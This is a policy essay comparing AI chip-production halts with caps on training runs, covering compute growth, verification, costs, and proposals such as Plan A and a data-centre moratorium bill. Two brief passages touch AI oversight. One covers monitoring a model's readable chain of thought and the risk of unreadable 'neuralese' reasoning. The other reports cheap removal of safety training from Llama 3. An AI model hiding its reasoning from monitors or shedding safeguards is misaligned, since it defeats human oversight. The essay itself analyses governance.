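# Halting chip production and capping training runs as two kinds of AI pause

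## What each kind of pause stops and what it leaves running

An AI pause stops or sharply slows the work that makes AI systems more capable. That work needs computing power ("compute"), which comes from specialised chips in large data centres, so most plans for a pause rely on controlling the chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) notes that such plans generally either limit access to large numbers of advanced chips or control what people do with them. A production halt is the extreme form of limiting access, in which nobody makes or delivers new AI chips but existing ones stay in use. A training cap is any deliberate limit on training, or on research into capabilities, that leaves the chip factories running.

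Suppose a developer has a million chips, each as powerful as an Nvidia H100. It uses half to answer customers' requests and half for research. Its largest training run so far used 100,000 of the research chips for 100 days. If its chip deliveries stop, it will still have a million chips, with no restrictions on how it uses them. It could train a model with five times as much compute as that run by using all 500,000 research chips for 100 days, or ten times as much by using them for 200 days. It could also stop serving customers and use those chips for training too.

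Under a cap on training runs, the same developer still receives new chips, but a regulator forbids any run larger than the last one. If the fleet grows 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as the world total, it reaches 2.5 million chips after one year and 6.25 million after two. The largest legal run, which used to occupy a tenth of the fleet for 100 days, then occupies only 1.6% of it for the same period. The developer can use the remaining chips to serve more customers, run many small experiments and generate text to train the next model.

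### From the factory to the training run

Several companies handle an AI chip before it is used to train a model. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and a few others design the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates most of the advanced ones, as Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains. Cloud companies and developers then install them in data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, while the AI laboratories of Google and Meta use hardware that their parent companies own.

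Each step in expanding computing capacity has its own delay. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that a developer can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, needs about half a year to buy tens of thousands, and waits one to two years for a new data centre (new chip factories take longer still). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a build time of about two years for the largest sites, which draw a gigawatt of power. Chips can also sit idle after delivery. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that its hardware took around three months after delivery to start earning money, though it had cut this to weeks by the end of that year.

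Because of these delays, the number of working chips would keep rising after a production halt began. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of those were running; if it takes six, about 12 million were. Had a halt started then, the working total would still have grown by a quarter in the first case, or two thirds in the second, as buyers installed chips they had already bought. Builders would also have kept finishing data centres, with few chips to put in them. A training cap has no such delay, because it applies to the next large run after it takes effect.

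### The stock, the flow and the rate of growth

The compute stock is all the AI chips installed and working at a given time, and the flow is what factories add to it each year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts both in H100-equivalents, dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number for an H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as 2.3 million. The calculation uses rated speeds, and for most of the estimates the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom. The count doesn't subtract retired chips, because so much of the stock is new that old chips hardly affect the total.

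When the stock of computing power grows 2.5-fold in a year, that year's additions are 1.5 times the stock at the start, so 60% of the stock at the end of the year is less than twelve months old. Without those additions, the stock would end the year at 40% of that size.

A production halt means that factories make no new chips. If they merely held output level, the stock of chips would keep growing by the same amount every year. A quota on chips per factory, which Barnett and colleagues mention as one thing inspectors could check, would slow growth without ending it. A full halt also stops growth in both the number of chips and their quality. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that the stock's total computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year, with a factor of 1.65 from more chips and 1.35 from better ones.

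Measured growth has been faster than that, although the estimates have come down. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the stock had tripled during 2025 and would probably grow about two- to threefold in 2026. The newest figures are lower again. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, report that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

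A stock that builds up from a steadily growing flow eventually grows at the same rate as the flow, whatever its earlier growth. The 3.3-fold figure still includes the surge of 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold in a year, so it should fall towards 2.5 and may go lower. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips. However, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, doubled its shipments in one quarter of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents, an eighth of all the computing capacity that was probably running at the end of 2025.

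All worked examples from here on assume 2.5-fold growth a year, or a doubling every nine months. At that rate, the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 become about 40 million by the end of 2026. Threefold growth would also be defensible. Over two years, it would give a factor of 9 instead of 6.25, a difference that matters, but less than several of the other unknowns.

### What the chips are doing

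Most of this stock is not part of the effort to build better frontier models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the five best-equipped developers at the end of 2025, from 1.7 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI down to 0.6 million at SpaceXAI. These total about 6.1 million, or 38% of a running stock of 16 million. The rest probably goes to recommendation and advertising systems, smaller developers, companies running freely downloadable models, and AI for images, biology or robotics.

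A frontier developer must divide its computing power between inference (running trained models for customers or its own staff) and research and development, which makes its models more capable. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. Research and development includes experiments, generating training data, and the final run that produces the finished model. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs, and other developers show the same pattern. A rule that covers only the largest final runs would therefore restrict a fairly small share of a developer's chip use.

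Safety researchers also need chips. They use them to test finished models for dangerous abilities, study the models' internals to find what causes their behaviour, and train altered copies to see whether a fix works. They share these chips with the rest of the company, so a pause that makes chips scarce also leaves safety researchers with fewer, unless someone reserves some for them.

Customers compete strongly with researchers for the existing chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, seems to grow about tenfold. The demand figure rests on rough proxies, but Epoch AI also found in May that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% so far in 2026, even though factories were still making and delivering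 chips. Under a production halt, customers and researchers would bid for a fixed number of chips. Under a cap on training runs, new chips would keep arriving and the capped runs could not absorb them, which should ease the shortage for customers.

### The accounting

Four factors set how much compute goes into training:

effective compute = stock × share used for training × time × algorithmic efficiency

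For a single run, the stock is all the developer's chips, the share is the fraction assigned to the run, and the time is how long the run lasts. Multiplying these three gives the run's physical compute, which is then multiplied by algorithmic efficiency to account for better methods. If a developer can now reach a given capability with half the compute it needed two years ago, efficiency has doubled, and each physical operation counts as two. Economists of AI call such improvement algorithmic progress.

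In the opening example, using a tenth of a million chips for 100 days gives 10 million chip-days. If each chip is an H100 that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training achieves 30% of that in practice, as Epoch AI assumes in a similar calculation, the run uses about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. With methods twice as efficient as in the reference year, its effective compute is 5.2 × 10²⁶.

Because the factors multiply, so do their growth rates. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If growth in the world's stock accounts for a factor of 2.5, the remaining factor of two must come from developers taking a larger part of the stock, giving more of it to single runs, and training for longer. This split is rough because the two rates cover different years, but it shows that training compute could keep growing for some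 time after the stock stopped growing. Epoch AI similarly argued that developers whose fleets grow more slowly could still raise training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger fraction. That fraction cannot exceed 100%, though, and a company would lose revenue if it stopped serving customers to free up compute for training.

A production halt freezes the stock of chips but leaves share, time and efficiency free to change. The effect of a training cap depends on whether it limits an absolute quantity or a share of compute. An absolute cap, such as a maximum number of operations per training run, limits the product of stock, share and time for any one run, while the stock, the number of runs and the efficiency of the methods keep rising. A share cap limits the percentage of a developer's compute that may go to capabilities research, so the permitted amount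 of research can grow with the developer's fleet.

The table shows the example developer over two years, assuming that half the fleet does research unless a rule requires otherwise and that the share cap is 10%.

| | Fleet after two years | Research chips after two years | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 6.25 million | 3.1 million | Whatever the fleet allows |
| Production halt | 1 million | 0.5 million, more if customers get less | Whatever the fleet allows |
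| Absolute cap | 6.25 million | 3.1 million | 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations |
| Share cap of 10% | 6.25 million | 0.6 million | Whatever a tenth of the fleet allows |

The share cap initially cuts the developer from 500,000 research chips to 100,000, far fewer than the production halt leaves it. But if the fleet grows 2.5-fold a year, the developer is back to 500,000 research chips after about 21 months and has more after that. To hold research compute level, a regulator would have to lower the percentage every year, to 40% of the previous year's figure. An absolute cap does not loosen as the fleet grows, but it becomes less restrictive as methods improve, because the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year.

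The two caps also require different kinds of inspection. To check an absolute cap, an inspector has to notice large runs and add up their operations. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay on whether slowing AI now leads to faster progress later, points out that this gets harder by default as total compute increases. In the example, the forbidden run shrinks from a tenth of the fleet to a sixtieth. To check a share cap, an inspector has to sort everything the developer runs into research and other uses. Some cases are hard to classify, since a model writing training data for its successor does much the same computation as a model answering a customer. The wording of either cap also matters, because a rule that covers only the main training run does not limit post-training (the further tuning of a model after that run) or inference. Barnett and colleagues treat limits on training, post-training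 and inference as separate capacities that a government may need.

The factors in the formula are not quite independent, although the formula treats them as if they were. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, so freezing the stock of chips probably slows algorithmic progress too. AI Impacts adds that some improvements appear, or start to help, only at larger scale. If so, capping the size of training runs would also slow algorithmic progress. Much of the argument over which pause does more depends on how strong these links are.

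The table also contains an example of overhang, meaning capacity for faster progress that a limit holds back and that developers could use quickly once the limit is lifted. The developer under an absolute cap ends with 6.25 million chips but can use only a small part of them in any one run. Lifting the cap would not necessarily bring catch-up growth, a period of faster than normal progress back towards the expected level.

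### Supply shocks and production bans

Chip production can halt because of an unplanned supply shock, such as a war, a disaster or the loss of a necessary input that closes the factories. It can also halt because governments agree to a production ban. Either way, developers are left with a fixed stock of chips. The parties to a ban can decide to end it at any time, whereas a supply shock lasts until engineers repair the damage or find a substitute, regardless of demand.

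Buyers would also see a ban coming, because governments would have to negotiate it. During the talks, every developer would have reason to order chips early and keep old ones in service. I don't expect hoarding alone to add much to the stock, because the factories are already short of capacity. TSMC said in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion that year on expansion, and Scientific American reports that customers were still asking for more. A rush of orders would mostly change who gets the chips. The length of the talks matters more. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, six months of negotiation would raise the level at which it freezes by 58%, and a full year would raise it by 150%.

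A shock and a ban also differ in whom they hit. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply, including chips that its companies use remotely through the cloud, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Part of that comes from China's own chipmakers. A disaster or war that closed TSMC's factories in Taiwan would stop most of the chips that American developers depend on, but could leave China's Huawei still producing. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output in 2028 would be only about 11% of Nvidia's, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as China makes for it. But if Nvidia were shipping nothing, even that small output would be a large part of the world's new compute, and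 China's share of the total stock would rise every year the shock lasted. A ban that China had joined would stop Huawei's production too, and would hold the American lead in installed chips roughly where it stood at signing.

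## The case for stopping chip production

People who want to stop chip production mostly do so because they believe a government can tell whether a factory is running far more easily than it can tell what a computer is doing. Some would only halt production, while others would also control the pace of software progress, forbid large training runs, or take existing chips out of service.

### Watching factories instead of software

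The simplest proposal comes from the technology executive Itay Knaan Harpaz, whose *We need a hardware moratorium now* (2026) calls for a full halt on making and selling AI chips meant for training clusters. Governments would enforce it through agreements with chip factories and export controls on the machines that print the finest circuits. Since companies use the same chips to train models and serve customers, the halt would in practice cover nearly all AI chips.

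Few companies can make the most advanced chips. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that the most advanced factories use. Each machine is as big as a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect that even an advanced country would need more than a decade to replicate the whole supply chain. A leading factory costs over $20 billion and takes years to build, so nobody is likely to build one in secret.

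Barnett and colleagues graded dozens of possible measures by how ready the technology is. They gave the top grade to verifiably shutting a chip factory and to watching for new ones, because a rival state can do this checking with satellite images and data on electricity use, without trusting anyone or sending anyone in. They gave the bottom grade to software that monitors what chips are running and to mechanisms built into chips to enforce rules on their use. But controls on a whole data centre, such as kill switches or limits on the connections between chips, also got the top grade.

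Data centres are not as easy to hide as Knaan Harpaz claims. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city, and that satellites can detect its heat and transmission lines. Putting the site inside a mountain would not help much, because running 10,000 chips on diesel generators would take about one tank truck of fuel a day, and 200,000 chips would take twenty. Inspectors can't see the computation from outside, and Yudkowsky and Soares think they need physical access to today's chips to check it. Training spread over many small sites would be harder to find, as a reader of Harpaz's essay objected, but that is mainly a problem for a training cap, because inspectors of a production halt don't have to find those sites.

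A halt to AI chip production is easiest to verify if whole factories close, but some of those factories and their equipment also make chips for phones and laptops. Yudkowsky and Soares think inspectors could let ordinary production continue while making sure no AI chips were made. However, Barnett and colleagues give inspections of working factories only a middle grade, meaning they still need significant effort. Advocates tend to promise both easy verification and little harm to consumers, but to some extent they have to choose between the two.

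### Open models and the existing stock

Knaan Harpaz also argues that anything done inside the leading companies soon stops mattering. Open models, whose trained weights anyone can download, have trailed the frontier by three to about fifteen months, depending on the measure. Users can then remove the safety training, as researchers did with Meta's Llama 3 70B in under an hour, on a single chip, for less than $2.50. So even if the leading companies made their models perfectly safe, within a couple of years at most somebody else would have an equally capable model without the safeguards. He concludes that a pause has to limit the chips available to everyone.

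This supports a production halt, but less than he suggests. A halt makes it harder for latecomers to buy chips, and he is glad that it would hurt them more than companies with large clusters. But it doesn't stop latecomers from matching today's frontier models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. On that trend, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years, and many organisations will still have that many. The halt helps against open copies of models that nobody has trained yet.

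Those future models might not need new chips either. The example run in the previous section used 10 million chip-days, and the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 could do that much work in 15 hours. Nobody could gather them all for one job, but the existing stock could support runs much larger than any so far. Knaan Harpaz answers that a halt would still limit the size of runs, and he expects the most dangerous abilities to come from runs much larger than current ones. He also thinks that a government that has already stopped production is better placed to negotiate a treaty. But he lists existing chips among the weak points of his plan and calls the halt necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

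The ceiling's value depends on how much hardware dangerous AI requires, which nobody knows. Barnett and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that this hardware might not exist yet, and that a moratorium's value would depend on how soon it came. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the stock has more than tripled since then, so even if they were right at the time, they may be wrong now. Knaan Harpaz worries that models may improve by spending longer on each answer, using ordinary hardware, in which case a ceiling on training clusters would leave much of the progress unrestrained.

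The existing stock of chips also makes his proposal bearable. Hospitals, weather forecasters and businesses would keep the computing they have, and he thinks safety researchers could work for years without larger training runs. He suggests lifting the halt once researchers can give meaningful guarantees about a model's behaviour from its internals, released weights resist the removal of safety training, and treaties include monitoring and enforcement. He offers these conditions tentatively, and they are demanding enough that the halt could last a very long time.

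### Who pays, and who joins

Knaan Harpaz expects halting chip production to cost trillions of dollars and cause a recession. By his figures, AI investment supplied between 20% and 40% of American economic growth in 2025, and seven technology companies made up 34% of the value of the S&P 500 in early 2026. He argues for acting soon, because a halt in 2023 would have cost investors tens of billions of dollars and every year of building makes stopping harder. One reader replied that it isn't obvious how fast the cost is rising. The economic damage is also a reason a government might never agree to a halt, however strong the case on safety.

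Chipmakers and construction firms would take the direct loss. Companies that already own chips might benefit, because customers would be bidding for a fixed supply. Knaan Harpaz names scientific computing, medical imaging and financial modelling among the uses that would suffer. Yudkowsky and Soares infer from Nvidia's revenue that AI accounts for the vast majority of demand for these chips, since recent growth far exceeds everything the company earned from them before. So scientists and other users are a small part of the market, but they would have to pay what AI companies pay.

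A production halt would affect AI developers' foreign rivals, whereas a national training cap would bind only domestic developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A halt at TSMC and ASML would affect everyone who buys from them, which is why Barnett and colleagues think a moratorium might even work unilaterally as a last resort. It would not be strictly unilateral, though, because TSMC is Taiwanese and ASML is Dutch.

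It also doesn't stop Huawei, which makes AI chips without EUV machines, so halting Huawei's production would require China's agreement. Knaan Harpaz thinks China might agree, because its government issued binding rules on generative AI in 2023 and fears anything that threatens its own control, and because the country is two or three generations behind on chips. He argues that a country losing a race gains from a freeze. But the freeze would also preserve the American lead, and a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask why China should accept second place indefinitely. Knaan Harpaz concedes that if China refused and raced ahead, America would have given up its position for no gain in safety, and he is prepared to consider even military confrontation in that case. If military confrontation is ruled out, the whole plan depends on China's consent.

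### Freezing hardware and advancing through software

Knaan Harpaz sees better software as a threat to the halt, but Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, would use it to make controlled progress. Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (Forethought, 2026) responds to Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China that would pause software and let compute grow. He suggests instead banning the production of compute and the building of factories, then raising capabilities slowly through better methods. His main reason is that a growing stock of chips would make any later burst of AI-driven research much faster if the deal collapsed, and would let more countries and companies start one.

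Davidson concedes that stopping chip production has a serious safety drawback. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and a person or another program can check this "chain of thought" for signs of a bad plan. A developer with more chips can make such a model larger and keep its reasoning readable. If the number of chips is fixed, the developer has to look for efficiency instead and may be tempted by "neuralese", in which a model reasons in strings of internal numbers that people can't read. Davidson therefore thinks that scaling through compute is probably safer in itself, and he calls this "a big deal".

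He replies that somebody will have to make neuralese systems safe eventually. Under Plan A, researchers would first use compute to build a very capable model with readable reasoning, and that model would help them with neuralese. Under his alternative, they would start work on neuralese with a weaker model to help them. The choice then depends on how much better the stronger model would be at helping and how likely the deal is to break down while the chips pile up, and nobody has measured either. If the deal is stable, he has little answer to the argument for readable reasoning.

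Software advances also leak more easily than chips, since an engineer can carry an idea out of the building, and a covert project with few chips gains from every better method that a legitimate project discovers. Davidson suggests tighter security and a preference for methods that work only at large scale. He also suggests designing software and hardware for each other, so that the best software runs badly on a covert project's machines. This last suggestion is hard to combine with his own plan, because a ban on chip production rules out new chips designed for the purpose. Legitimate projects would have to write software for existing hardware that covert projects are unlikely to have, such as Google's chips or very large clusters.

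Davidson's version differs from a production halt alone because it also needs somebody to hold software progress to a slow pace, a kind of limit that Knaan Harpaz believes nobody can verify. If the control on software fails, the halt still limits developers to the chips that existed at the start. Davidson says he isn't sure which way of scaling is safer, but he leans towards starting with software because it would be easier to switch to hardware later than the other way round.

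### Stopping production and limiting training together

The idea of pausing chip production and training together is older than the recent proposals. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described the pause he would want if everyone shared his view of the risks. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. The pause would be global and would stop work on making general AI more capable, production of the hardware most useful for large training runs, and research into methods that would significantly help capabilities. It might last for decades, or AI might advance in small steps with a pause after each.

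He included hardware because lifting a temporary government ban on large training runs could bring extraordinarily fast progress and a fiercer international race if the ban had left chips, algorithms and later tuning alone. Even without limits on hardware, he thought an American moratorium on the largest runs would probably be good if the legislature passed it with broad public support, because it would show other countries how seriously America took the danger. He thought a weakly enforced executive order, likely to be reversed by the next president, would be bad. He had low confidence in both judgments, and in practice he backed company policies that set conditions for a pause.

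Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same three targets by listing the sources of progress: better chips, more chips running for longer, and better algorithms. Scher and his co-authors, who work at Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explain most clearly why they think one limit would fail without the others. Capabilities rise with both compute and algorithms, so if a government blocks one, developers can keep making progress through the other.

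The compute needed for a given AI result falls both steadily and in sudden jumps. If it keeps falling threefold a year, a result that takes 100,000 chips now would take about 400 after five years and about 15 after eight, with the same training time. Inspectors would then have to look for a cluster small enough to fit in a university laboratory. As an example of a jump, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of normal progress. A jump like that could come with little warning, and an approach other than deep learning might need far less compute from the start. A production halt would probably slow the threefold trend, and how much is the main question to settle before accepting that a halt alone is too weak.

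In their view, a training cap alone fails for a different reason. Inspectors have to know where the chips are, which gets harder as more chips spread. Monitoring only new chips wouldn't be enough, even if they soon outnumbered old ones, because a secret project needs a certain number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's total. A production halt makes inspection much easier because the number of chips to find stops rising and a forbidden run no longer shrinks each year as a fraction of all other computing.

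Surprisingly, given these arguments, the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues wouldn't stop chip production. According to MIRI's *Summary*, chip factories would have to accept monitoring or shut down. Countries would move any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, into monitored sites. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about 1/260 of the example run in the previous section, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, more efficient AI chips and chip manufacturing methods. By this report's definitions, the treaty is a very strict training cap combined with tight control of the supply chain.

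In July 2025 the same researchers, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, proposed a "Chip Production Moratorium" and judged that limits on existing chips and on algorithms would help but might not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades. Four months later, with a fourth author, they called research limits necessary. The two positions are compatible if the July plan assumes a very early start, before anyone has built enough hardware for dangerous AI. But that assumption can hold only for a limited time, and by the end of 2026 it looks much weaker than it did. The later position seems safer to rely on, at least for a pause meant to last decades.

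### Taking existing chips away

Scher and colleagues admit that a country could break out of their treaty quickly, because it would already have the chips, and other countries might have little time to respond. If governments decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The researchers chose the milder plan because it keeps today's AI in use, and they are optimistic that good verification and a will to enforce the rules would be enough.

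David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Evitable, argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that people can stop AI but need to target the chips. The most thorough way to do this is to close the advanced chip factories and the firms that equip them, and to collect the chips. Governments could buy out the companies and pay above the market price for undeclared chips. They would also have to track the specialists who know how to build such factories. Supporters argue that consumers would miss little apart from AI itself, since phones and laptops have barely improved in a decade.

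This version answers the objection about existing stock better than any other, and it is by far the most expensive. It gives up the main comfort in Knaan Harpaz's plan, which is that current uses carry on. It also leaves open how much to close, since TSMC's factories make phone chips too. And it makes any remaining chips more valuable. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips is 0.25% of a stock of 40 million, but it would be 10% if only a million chips remained in the world. The search would have to be much more thorough than under a plain halt, and a government that distrusted its neighbour would have more reason to keep some chips back.

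### Bans on new data centres

Most of the political effort in the United States has gone into a different measure, a ban on new AI data centres. On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to impose one, which Sanders' office described as a pause in AI development that would let democracy catch up (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The office counted more than 100 communities that had already enacted their own moratoriums. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

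When the sponsors announced the bill, Daly judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*). The November midterms widened its support. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that Hawley, a Republican senator, urged his party to act on a moratorium before it lost its majority, and Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports a similar call from leading House Democrats. Many of these supporters care about electricity bills and noise. Sanders goes further in *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026), asking for a pause on AI development itself.

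Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would act one step after chip production, by forbidding anyone to build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress passes laws on product safety, workers' share of the gains, and the effects of data centres on utility bills, the environment and local communities. The definition covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define, and any site above 20 megawatts that has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI chips. Twenty megawatts is enough for something like 15,000 H100s, assuming each chip draws roughly as much power as an American home.

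The text of the ban does not stop factories from making chips. American companies could not put new chips into new buildings, and because the ban covers upgrades, they probably could not use them to replace older chips in existing buildings. But they could still buy and store them. At recent growth rates, a year's production exceeds the existing stock, so a long ban could leave more chips in warehouses than in use. A production halt would prevent those chips from being made. Like a halt, the ban would be slow to limit training, because developers would keep all the chips already installed.

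The economic objection also applies here. *Sanders Admits AI Data Center Ban Could Cause a Recession* (Bolt, 2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall, reports that Sanders accepts the risk of a recession and blames the technology companies for ignoring the consequences of their spending. A data-centre ban would hit builders and equipment suppliers immediately, and chipmakers once customers stopped buying chips they couldn't use.

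The bill's effect abroad depends on its export clause. The clause would ban sending AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws, and the list of required laws is so long that probably no country qualifies today. Sanders's office presents this as the way to end the global race. If American officials could enforce the clause on Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships straight to a third country, there would be almost nowhere legal to install them, and orders would collapse. The ban would then nearly halt production for everyone except Huawei and its customers. If officials couldn't enforce it on those shipments, data centres elsewhere could buy the chips that America has been taking, which make up nearly three quarters of the world's new compute.

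## The case for limiting training while chip production continues

The best-known call for an AI pause would have limited training but not chip production. In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asking developers to train nothing more capable than GPT-4 for six months. None of the leading developers paused. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay from June 2026, argues that such a pause gains little. The extra time comes early, when researchers know much less about the systems they fear than they will later, and the pause doesn't directly limit the experiments that produce better methods. The pauses proposed in 2026 would last longer, and most would limit research as a whole instead of only the biggest training runs.

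### Plan A

The most detailed proposal is Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen et al., 2026) presents the plan as a year-by-year story, intended as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, and superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people in every way) then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

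The two governments don't trust each other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the plan, explains the method in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Chip designers and factories may ship new chips only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries check the deliveries. The governments also look for chips already sold. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. Owners then move all the chips to licensed sites, which each side can audit with monitoring equipment that would take a year or two to develop.

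The plan estimates that this search would find 98.5% of existing chips. If the world had 40 million H100-equivalents, as it probably will at the end of 2026, the missing 1.5% would be 600,000, as many as SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. No single project would hold all of them, and the plan estimates that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. *Additional Research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and still have substantial uncertainty.

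The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* divides the licensed sites into two types. Inference data centres run approved models for customers, and only the models' answers may leave the site. Research data centres can also run experiments and train new models, with American and Chinese auditors present. Technology companies still own the research sites, but nearly all the research there is public, apart from the model weights and some of the data. A company that wanted to cheat would have to fool everyone who reads its logs, not just a few officials. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms, because their competitors would see them immediately.

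After a roughly six-month shutdown of large-scale AI research, the two governments in Plan A let capabilities rise again under a shared ceiling, which they raise together. Compute grows about fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) from 2030 to 2033, then by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year (0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude) from 2034 to 2040. Frontier training compute already grows about fivefold a year, so the plan hardly slows hardware growth in its early years. Instead, it slows AI progress through the capability ceiling and limits on how fast companies may improve their algorithms. In the mid-2030s, the governments stop at models about as able as the best human experts and spend years using them to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

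### Why Plan A wants more hardware

Like Davidson, the paper argues that better algorithms would leak to secret projects, so it favors getting most of the remaining progress from larger training runs. It estimates, very roughly, that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full openness. Even if researchers had to work inside a guarded site and could publish only redacted reports, it estimates that 47% would leak, because they would still go home.

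Hidden chips also matter less as the legal stock grows. Three years of fivefold growth would multiply the stock about 125 times, so hidden chips equal to 1.5% of the stock at the start would equal only about 0.01% of it at the end. In the public discussion of the plan, the AI Futures Project argued that a secret project with 100,000 chips would have little strategic value in such a world.

The plan also relies on the chips to run millions, later billions, of expert-level AI systems that would do safety research, cure diseases and produce enough wealth to give every country a reason to stay in the deal. *Our Response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to a critic, concedes that the proposal makes sense only if AI can become much smarter than people and cause explosive growth. Someone who doubts that will see a complicated plan with little benefit.

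Davidson draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts, because all those chips would still exist if the deal collapsed. Governments may also be bad at regulating algorithms. One reader in the AI Futures Project discussion imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about training data that makes its chatbot smoother to use, and the model also turns out to be slightly smarter. An American agency with 200 staff spends weeks finding out why. By then companies elsewhere have copied the method, and nobody thinks it worth a diplomatic fight. The reader would trust governments more to control factories and lithography machines, because they are physical objects.

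This is a serious problem for Plan A, and openness alone won't solve it. A company that publishes a discovery still gets a head start, and publication attracts researchers. Romeo Dean, one of the plan's authors, has accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation. The project replied to the reader that dismantling the chip supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better, and that its own modelling didn't settle the question.

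### Limits that America could impose alone

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. A week later, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed measures that the government could take without waiting for other countries.

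The simplest option is a temporary pause on training. Companies could use their compute only for outside customers and would have to leave the rest idle. Proponents of the pause think the government could order it today with little preparation, but they see it as a stopgap until inspectors can enforce more precise limits.

The finer version would require each company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The developer with a million chips would go from 500,000 research chips to 250,000 for published safety work and 50,000 for capabilities. A company could get around the 70% requirement by having a "customer" generate training data and sell it back, so the rules would also forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' conversations. Auditors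 with the same access as trusted employees would check compliance, though whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

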